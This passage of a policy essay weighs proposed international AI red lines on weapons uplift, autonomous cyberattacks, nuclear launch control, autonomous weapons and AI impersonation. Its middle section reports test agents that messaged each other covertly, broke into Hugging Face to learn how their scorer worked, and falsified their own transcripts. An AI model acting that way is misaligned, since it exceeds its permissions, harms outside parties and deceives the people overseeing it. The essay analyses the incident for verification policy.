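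Incident reporting, one of those practices, would help with mutual recognition. The panel observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, and governments that read the same reports would also know what their rivals had read. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would let governments examine the evidence of a crossing together instead of guessing what the others had concluded.

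### Ratings

The ratings below include the timed shutdown drill, which is easier to check than the termination principle but covers only copies a company has registered.

| Line | Difference in kind | Mutual recognition | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system that takes actions to increase its power unduly | Weak: every useful agent gains some access, and "unduly" sets no stopping point | Weak: observers read even the Hugging Face incident in opposite ways | Partial: logs can show what an agent acquired, but the operator holds them |
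| No system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other lines | Partial: deliberate concealment differs from a poor test result, but "consistently" is a matter of degree | Weak: scientists from China and the West agree on the danger, but governments have no common standard for a crossing | Weak: a system that crosses the line can also pass the test for it |
| No system that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of it | Partial: a system that nobody can stop is a clear case, but "immediately" and "meaningful" are matters of degree | Partial: governments endorse human control but may mean different things by it | Partial: inspectors can watch a shutdown at a known site but cannot rule out copies elsewhere |
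| Every registered copy of a commercial system stops within a fixed time of an unannounced order | Partial: each drill has a clear result, but the time limit is arbitrary | Partial: all sides could read the same clock, but no government has adopted the rule | Strong: inspectors from rival states could watch the same drill |

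## Help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks

One of the remaining two Beijing lines concerns help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other concerns cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself. The first is more salient, while the second is easier to observe. Governments have treated biological and chemical weapons as a separate category for decades, but outsiders can hardly see how much an AI system helps someone make one. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it within days, but governments have continued to break into each other's computers.

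### What the weapons line borrows from existing bans

The red line on weapons builds on an existing focal point. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 already ban whole categories of weapon. The IDAIS signatories drew on limits that governments had already accepted when they wrote that no AI system should violate either convention.

The other half of the line limits help with designing such weapons, which can range from explaining what a protein is to supplying a complete plan. Students and vaccine researchers need much of the same help. The signatories therefore prohibited only systems that "substantially" increase someone's ability, so governments would have to decide how much help is too much. The armies of the Second World War didn't have to decide how much gas was too much, because their rule was "no gas".

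Other versions leave the adverb out. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, refers to systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction", and Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit deploying any that "facilitate the development" of them. Read literally, this simpler wording could cover even a chatbot that explains school biology. Each government would probably apply its own threshold without telling the others what it was.

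The verbs matter too, because designing a weapon is different from building one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a 2022 experiment with a specialised model for discovering medicines. After simple modifications, the model generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. On a literal reading of "design", the model may have crossed the Beijing line two years before the scientists wrote it. A government that read the line as a limit on building weapons would conclude that the model had not crossed it, because it produced only predictions.

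This red line also covers two different dangers. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns in a statement on biosecurity that AI could make it easier for malicious people to produce a dangerous agent, and could increase the maximum harm by helping to design pathogens worse than those found in nature. Easier production would allow more people to attempt an attack, while worse pathogens would increase the damage that a few skilled people could do. A system might contribute to one danger and not the other, so a single threshold for "substantially" would not fit both.

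### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with ordinary tools and *p*₁ the chance when AI is added, the absolute uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the relative uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀. If 2 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 4 per cent succeed with it, the absolute uplift is only two percentage points, but twice as many novices succeed.

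Raman and colleagues recommend uplift studies for weapons rather than direct estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, like those engineers make for nuclear plants. For rare events, such estimates are too uncertain to be much use. Raman and colleagues cite one that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other experts heavily contested even that wide range.

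In most of these studies, participants write a plan for a fictional attack, and experts score it for accuracy and completeness. Someone with no laboratory experience may still fail to carry out a good plan. Before a much larger trial in 2025, the few public studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or used short tasks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI, and the other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled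 the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but nobody told them which materials or methods to use. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

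The other results were more favourable to AI. Participants who had it succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive and growing, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by a quarter to AI more than doubling it. The researchers put the chance of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent.

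Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those who did not have them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that required analysing genetic sequences.

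The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent, a factor of 1.42. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The result provides little reassurance about newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

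### Why "substantial" can be read either way

Two governments could accept every number in the trial and still disagree about whether the models had crossed the Beijing red line. The first and last rules below come from Raman and colleagues, and the other two are invented but reasonable.

| A government might call the help substantial if AI... | Result of the trial | Line crossed? |
|---|---|---|
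| raises the chance of success by at least 25 percentage points | 1.4 points lower for the core tasks | No |
| makes success at a typical task at least a quarter more likely | 42 per cent more likely, on the central estimate | Yes |
| might double the chance of success at a typical task | The interval extends to 2.62 times | Yes |
| closes half the gap between novices and experts at any stage, and by at least 10 points | 13.5 points higher for growing cells | Depends on the experts |

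The rule of 25 percentage points is lenient when success is rare. Starting from 6.6 per cent, a model would have to make success almost five times as likely to cross the line, so one that tripled the number of successful novices would be permitted. The rule about experts is hard to apply because the trial did not include any. AI would have closed more than half the gap in growing cells if experts succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but not if they succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

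Governments would also have to choose between testing the central estimate and testing the upper end of the interval, either of which Raman and colleagues consider legitimate. A cautious government would prefer the upper end, but under that rule a small, imprecise study is more likely to find a violation than a large one, so a company could sometimes reverse a finding of violation by paying for more participants.

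"Substantial" already has two meanings in practice. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley use it for roughly the level that Anthropic then called its yellow line, a 25 per cent absolute increase in accuracy. Anthropic used it to describe the lowering of barriers at its higher red line, where a non-expert reaches the level of a human expert. Raman and colleagues call that level severe. If researchers and a company concerned about the same weapons use the word so differently, rival governments are unlikely to agree on its meaning without defining it.

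A red line also needs a baseline to compare new models with. If the baseline is existing models, the permitted risk can keep rising without anyone crossing the line. Suppose governments prohibit any model that makes success 1.5 times as likely as before. Five successive models that each make it 1.2 times as likely would all be legal, but together they would make it about 2.5 times as likely. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and note that Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used the internet as it was in 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline like this is better, though it becomes harder to reconstruct each year. In the laboratory trial, the researchers already had to block the AI summaries in search results.

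### Who could check the weapons line

Of the two treaties, only the chemical one has a verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the Global Call's FAQ, the OPCW began listing possible misuses of AI for chemical weapons in a report of March 2026, and the campaign's organisers hope that such work will lead to red lines. Because most governments already recognise the OPCW, its list has a better chance of becoming a shared reference point than one from a company or a university, though it does not settle how much help is too much. Biology has no comparable body to publish such a list, although it is the subject of the largest uplift trial.

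Even the OPCW, whose inspectors can find and count chemical weapons stockpiles, would find uplift hard to inspect because it depends on both the model and the person using it. Measuring uplift properly also takes months. In the trial with novices, participants finished work in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the trial ended.

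Inspectors would also need to agree on whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, since users can get around nearly all of them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards with further training. A company that sells access to a closed model would reply that its customers only use the protected version. Both tests are reasonable, but a model could pass one and fail the other.

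Secrecy makes a joint judgment even harder. Inspectors would learn the most from a test that comes close to a real weapon, but no government would want its rivals or the public to read the full results. The novice trial avoided this problem by using a stand-in for the dangerous work, which made it possible to publish the methods for everyone to examine. But critics can always argue that the stand-in was too easy or too hard.

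### What counts as a serious cyberattack

According to Tsinghua University, the scientists who met in London in 2026 expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to become a serious threat first, with the misuse of biology "not far behind". The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covers only attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The signatories did not say how large a loss must be to count as serious, or to whom it must be serious. An agent that steals $2,000 from each of 10,000 people takes $20 million in total, but each theft alone is too small to concern a foreign ministry. The phrase "equivalent harm" is even vaguer. An attack on a nuclear command system would clearly qualify regardless of the financial loss, but it is less clear whether the theft of a company's private software would.

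Raman and colleagues suggest that governments may need a bright line for weapons sooner than for cyberattacks, because programmers can repair software more quickly and cheaply than anyone can build physical defences against a new pathogen. For cyberattacks they favour a more adaptive approach. This is sensible for a single regulator, but rivals would each have to guess how far the other had adapted its limit.

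### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a test that OpenAI was running on its own systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to learn the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents mainly used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.6 Sol.

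OpenAI invited outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work on to further agents. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

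Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. METR's team, which had access to the agents' written reasoning, later concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

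According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data service, gained administrator-level control of one group of its computers, downloaded four private collections of code, and accessed some internal data. They also exploited one other outside service and entered several more using login details that people had left exposed on the internet.

### Whether the attack crossed the line

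Three published wordings of the line lead to three different answers.

| Wording | Did the attack cross it? |
|---|---|
| AI systems must not break into computer systems (World Economic Forum) | Yes |
| No system able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm (Beijing) | Probably, if ability is enough; disputed, if the loss must have happened |
| No uncontrolled release of offensive cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure (Global Call) | Doubtful, since OpenAI did not release the agents and Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure |

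The World Economic Forum's example has no threshold for damage, so anyone who accepts that a break-in took place must accept that the agents crossed the line. The Beijing wording does set a threshold. OpenAI describes mostly unauthorised access and copying, which is hard to value in money. The signatories did not say whether the cost of cleaning up after an attack counts. METR's team alone used free computing credits worth about $400,000 to work out what had happened.

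However, this red line concerns what an AI is able to do, so the agents could have crossed it without causing a serious loss. An intruder with administrator control of a company's computers can usually delete data or shut down services. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This suggests that the agents' goals, rather than their abilities, limited the damage.

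It is harder to say which "AI system" was able to do this. METR's team found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A tester who examined only one agent might honestly report that it had not crossed the line. It is sensible to count agents that work together as one system, but then a company could cross the line by running more copies of a model that had already passed every test. A register of models, as the Beijing signatories proposed, would show no change.

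The remaining condition is that the system acts autonomously, and the attack met it on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack practice targets and had switched off safeguards, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The attack therefore probably crossed the Beijing line, but a government that wanted to deny it could make respectable arguments about the size of the harm and the meaning of "system".

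### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack and could see that software was taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but could not tell which model was behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and announced the connection the next day.

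The victim could show that a red line had been crossed, but the public learned whose agents had carried out the attack because OpenAI came forward. Investigators might have traced it eventually, but a company in a rival country, or one that feared sanctions, would have had less reason to come forward.

OpenAI could also have known much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of shared software. They shut it down, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as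 warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. This matters for verification because people with full access to the records did not see what they meant. Inspectors who relied on the company to report its own incidents would have heard nothing in time to prevent the attack.

The outside investigation was unusually open for this industry, but OpenAI set its limits. The investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's team wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They had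 too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Many agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts and deceive the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. An honest company could therefore give inspectors complete logs that its own agents had altered.

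METR argues in an article by The Decoder that a full investigation of this kind should also establish whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. That could take weeks or months, although a narrower inquiry could provide the basic facts sooner. OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. That is slow if agents are still at large, but publication gave every government the same detailed account at the same time.

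### Who gave the order

Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. The two companies had exchanged information, and OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. Governments that distrust each other would find it much harder to accept that an attack was unintended. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital, or an American company's agents broke into a Chinese one, the company might have ordered the attack, the agents might have exceeded their instructions, or someone else might have been using a stolen copy of the model. The victim's records could look the same in all three cases. The company's government would call the attack an accident whether or not it was innocent, so the other government would have little reason to believe that explanation without access to the company's records.

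Because the Beijing line includes the word "autonomously", a government accused of crossing it could reply that its own hackers had directed the system at every step. That would admit to an ordinary cyberattack, which may carry a smaller penalty than crossing an AI red line. A company might instead blame the agents, which would put it over the Beijing line but make the attack look less deliberate. A rule that ignored intent would remove the incentive for either defence, because the operator would be responsible in both cases.

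Governments could forbid AI agents to enter any computer without its owner's permission. This is broader than the rule against running on a stranger's computer, since an agent can read or copy files without installing itself there. It would cover the Hugging Face attack without any argument about the size of the loss. But it would also cover many minor break-ins and much of the work of intelligence agencies, which governments are very unlikely to give up. They could exempt their own agencies and apply the rule only to companies, but a company caught breaking it might then claim to be working for the state.

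There is little existing restraint on cyberattacks to build on. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, complains that "the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken" and that AI is lowering the threshold for attacks between countries. Such a taboo may never have existed. But if the ministry is right, negotiators would have to rebuild a limit that others have already seen fail, and Schelling was unsure whether even the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could have recovered from that.

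### Ratings

The second row rates the part of the Beijing line that refers to the weapons conventions. That part scores well largely because it forbids only what the conventions already forbid. The last row rates the rule against entering computers without permission.

| Line | Difference in kind | Mutual recognition | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Partial: the weapons are a category apart, but help with them is a matter of degree | Partial: governments agree on the weapons, but nobody has settled what "substantially" means | Weak: even a trial with 153 people could not show whether the models helped much, and newer models arrived before it ended |
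| No use of AI to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Strong: the conventions already ban the weapons outright | Strong: governments accepted both bans long before AI was an issue | Partial: the chemical convention has inspectors, but the biological one does not |
| No system able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Partial: a crippling attack is a clear case, but "serious" and "equivalent" are matters of degree | Weak: similar wordings give different verdicts on the same attack | Partial: victims can often detect an attack, but may need the operator to reveal whose system it was |
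| No AI agent enters a computer without its owner's permission | Strong: any confirmed break-in is a crossing | Weak: governments break into computers themselves and would want exemptions | Partial: a victim can prove the break-in more easily than who was behind it |

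## Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and other limits on use

The chance that an outsider would notice a violation varies widely across the Global Call's limits on use, because some concern secret military decisions and others concern things that could happen to anyone with a phone.

### One sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English version of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words. China's formal summary of the talks, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has "stressed" instead of "affirmed"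 and leaves out a vaguer sentence in the American summary about prudence in military AI. The nuclear sentence is therefore the only point about military AI that both governments included in their main record of the meeting.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before. He called human control over nuclear use a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The idea had already come up in unofficial talks. Brookings (2025), the Washington think tank that runs a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University, says the American and Chinese experts agreed on human control of launch decisions, among other points.

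The line is easy to recognise because it concerns a single decision, so neither government has to say how much AI is too much in its radar stations or war games. Broader wording makes agreement much harder. In 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", which include a great deal of equipment that has no part in the final decision. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but China did not. The opposition suggests that the consensus does not extend far beyond the launch decision, although voting against the resolution did not mean supporting launches by software.

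### How a limit can hold without inspection

Outsiders have almost no way to check whether a person or an AI would make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The evidence is in launch procedures and software that governments guard closely, because a rival who understood them might learn how to prevent a retaliatory strike. An inspector could see an officer at the console and still not know whether the software could launch a missile without the officer. Even an actual launch would not show outsiders whether a person or an AI had ordered it.

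The line also permits a president with six minutes to decide to follow the recommendation of an AI warning system, because the president still makes the decision. Many people would find this nearly as alarming as what the line prohibits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must be left to humans.

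A limit that nobody can inspect may nevertheless hold if each side has its own reason to keep it. Suppose a government is considering whether to let an AI system retaliate automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. Let *g* be the security it would gain if its rival keeps humans in control, and *g* + *s* the larger gain if the rival has already automated and could strike faster. Let *c* be the cost of the risk that the system launches by mistake. If *p* is the chance it assigns to the rival having automated, it will keep humans in control as long as *g* + *ps* is less than *c*, or

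*p* < (*c* − *g*)/*s*.

If *c* is greater than *g* + *s*, a government has no reason to automate, even without an agreement. If *c* is less than *g*, it will automate whatever its rival does. The Lima statement could matter only when *c* is between *g* and *g* + *s*. With *g* = 1, *s* = 2 and *c* = 2, for example, each side keeps humans in control as long as it thinks the chance that the other has automated is below 50 per cent. The line is then a focal point, since each government keeps to it partly because it expects the other to.

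A public statement may reduce *p* a little, since a general who proposed automatic launch would be contradicting the president. But governments can easily make statements they don't keep, and other evidence may raise *p*. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has called the Lima principle an important point of convergence, but has also noted signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. If one government discovered that the other had automated, its most likely response might be to do the same. The Lima principle therefore falls short of a red line, because crossing a red line is supposed to bring a penalty.

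The agreement also required little of either side. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." The two countries' apparent compliance with the principle is therefore weak evidence that they could keep to a limit that one of them badly wanted to cross.

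### The unwritten understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on something much broader than the Lima principle. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

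The two limits differ. An AI-controlled drone that selected and destroyed a single truck would violate the first but probably not the second, because destroying one truck is not a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since a person who switched on the drone in the morning was involved in some sense.

VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. A written text might have settled which limit the presidents meant. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin did approve a written declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Putin acknowledged that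 nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Schelling's wartime limits were often unwritten too, but the armies could see each other keep to them. The Shenzhen understanding restricts what happens inside military headquarters, so a Chinese general and an American one could each believe they were keeping to it while following different rules. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence within about a day.

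### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals that would make some of these limits more precise. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

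A limit on attacking command systems has one advantage over a limit on launch decisions, because the victim might notice a violation. As with other cyberattacks, though, the victim would struggle to tell whether a human had ordered the attack, and might have only minutes to decide. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would avoid this problem, but armed forces would probably resist it because they may want to be able to disable an enemy's command systems in a war.

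Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents to address the shortage of time. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Later that month, the two countries agreed only in general terms to set up a channel for AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't help if nobody answered, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She expects officials would wait for China's top leaders to settle on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The caller might also be lying, though even a false claim of an accident could give both sides a reason to pause.

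Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This has already proved hard. The dialogue's experts wrote what Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* calls "parallel glossaries", one American and one Chinese, so that each side could at least see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that more than a year after their publication, the two sides had no agreed glossary. The Chinese participants had begun to define meaningful human control more concretely, while the phrase was "notably absent" from the American terminology.

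Experts disagree about whether governments should attempt more. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues for defining and mutually recognising security red lines, which is close to the second of the three tests. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers joint red lines on subjects such as autonomous military escalation too ambitious for the next phase of official talks. That may be right about the timetable, but agreeing on one definition would be a smaller task than agreeing on a list of prohibitions, and most of the prohibitions would need that definition.

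### How "meaningful" makes a yes-or-no line gradual

Most states in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons accept a description that sounds like a yes-or-no test: once activated, the weapon can select and attack a target without further human intervention (Palayer and Bruun, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) points out that armed forces have used weapons with autonomous functions for decades. One is the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from incoming missiles. A ban on every weapon that fits the description could include it, and navies would be reluctant to give it up because a sailor may be too slow to approve each shot.

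Many governments and campaigners have instead asked for a ban on weapons without "meaningful human control". Such a ban could still permit the Phalanx, but it replaces the yes-or-no test with a judgment about how much control is enough.

Suppose an officer sees a column of tanks and sends a drone to attack any tank within one square kilometre during the next ten minutes. The drone selects the target, but the officer knows roughly what it will find, so most people would probably say the officer is in control. Now suppose the officer sends the same drone to search 100 square kilometres for a day. The area multiplied by the time is 14,400 times as large, and the drone may encounter ambulances, tractors or surrendering soldiers that the officer never considered. The officer loses meaningful control somewhere between these two orders, but no particular area or duration marks the change. An inspector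 could not tell which order the drone had received by taking it apart.

Negotiators have not agreed on a definition either. According to Palayer and Bruun, after more than a decade of talks states still disagreed in 2024 about how to describe the human role, which weapons to include and whether the word "lethal" belonged in the definition. They did agree that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already rules out any weapon that armed forces cannot use lawfully. Most states, but not Russia and a few others, also accepted that this excludes weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control, though what counts as "reasonably" is again a matter of degree.

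A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a sharper line. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for such a ban, describing it as "a moral line that must not be crossed". New Zealand, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have also argued that autonomous weapons should attack only objects. This rule would still allow the Phalanx, and nobody would have to measure human control. Some cases are awkward, since a tank usually has people in it, but soldiers and the public could understand the difference between targeting vehicles and targeting individuals. Germany, Israel and Britain opposed categorical limits of this type, arguing that whether a weapon complies with the law depends on the context.

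Either version would be hard to check. Witnesses or video may show that a drone killed someone, but they seldom show whether a distant operator had chosen that person. The operator's records might show this, but the army that fired the weapon would hold them.

### The 2026 vote and the Geneva compromise

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The American position appears to have hardened. When the committee approved its first resolution on the subject in 2023, five states opposed it and eight, including China, abstained, but the United States did neither (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). However, that resolution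 mainly asked for a report, which is much easier to accept than negotiations. The United States had already opposed a mandate for treaty talks in 2024, when the General Assembly passed a weaker text by 166 votes to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

A General Assembly majority cannot bind the states that vote against it. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal. Before the convention's review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed.

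The parties settled instead, early on 21 November, on a two-year process due to finish in 2028. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are fair, because the talks now have an instrument to produce and a date for it, but opponents can still refuse a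 binding one in 2028.

The United States, Russia and Israel led the opposition to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while nearly 100 states wanted a treaty soon. Campaigners say the military powers want a free hand to develop the weapons. In earlier rounds of talks, the governments themselves gave more technical reasons:

- Russia, along with Türkiye, insisted on an agreed definition before any discussion of rules. It also complained in 2023 that the General Assembly was undermining the expert group in Geneva.
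- The United States rejected a proposal to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace afterwards. It argued that an army can comply with the law of war without those features.
- Israel argued that legality depends on the circumstances in which an army uses a weapon.

Some of these objections have merit. For example, negotiators need to know what they are banning. But a government that insists on an agreed definition first, in a body where it can veto any definition, can postpone the rules for as long as it likes. The states that would give up the most under a ban are also among those that can block it. Schelling illustrated this difficulty in his unequal games with a difference of one dollar.

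### AI systems that pass as people

The Global Call's other limits on use concern civilian life, where a single regulator can often act without waiting for rival governments. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the uses it prohibits.

Impersonation is not one of those prohibited uses, so a chatbot may sound like a person. But the Act requires its developer to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Because of this exception, companies need not label a talking toy, but the line depends on what a sensible person would notice, which will change as voices and video improve. The Global Call's example is broader in one respect, because it applies whether or not the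 developer meant to mislead anyone.

A narrower rule could forbid an AI system from denying that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. A single false answer would violate it, and nobody would have to judge what was obvious.

Ordinary users and journalists are better placed to test this line than any of the military ones, because the system has to talk to them. Suppose a company secretly uses AI in one in ten customer conversations. A journalist who starts 20 conversations has about an 88 per cent chance of reaching the AI at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88) and can ask each time whether a human is replying. Proving that the answer was false is harder. An agent who holds 50 conversations at once is almost certainly software, but one who replies slowly and makes spelling mistakes could be a person or software. Final proof may have to come from an employee or the company's records. Criminals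 who use fake identities will also be harder to trace than a company.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

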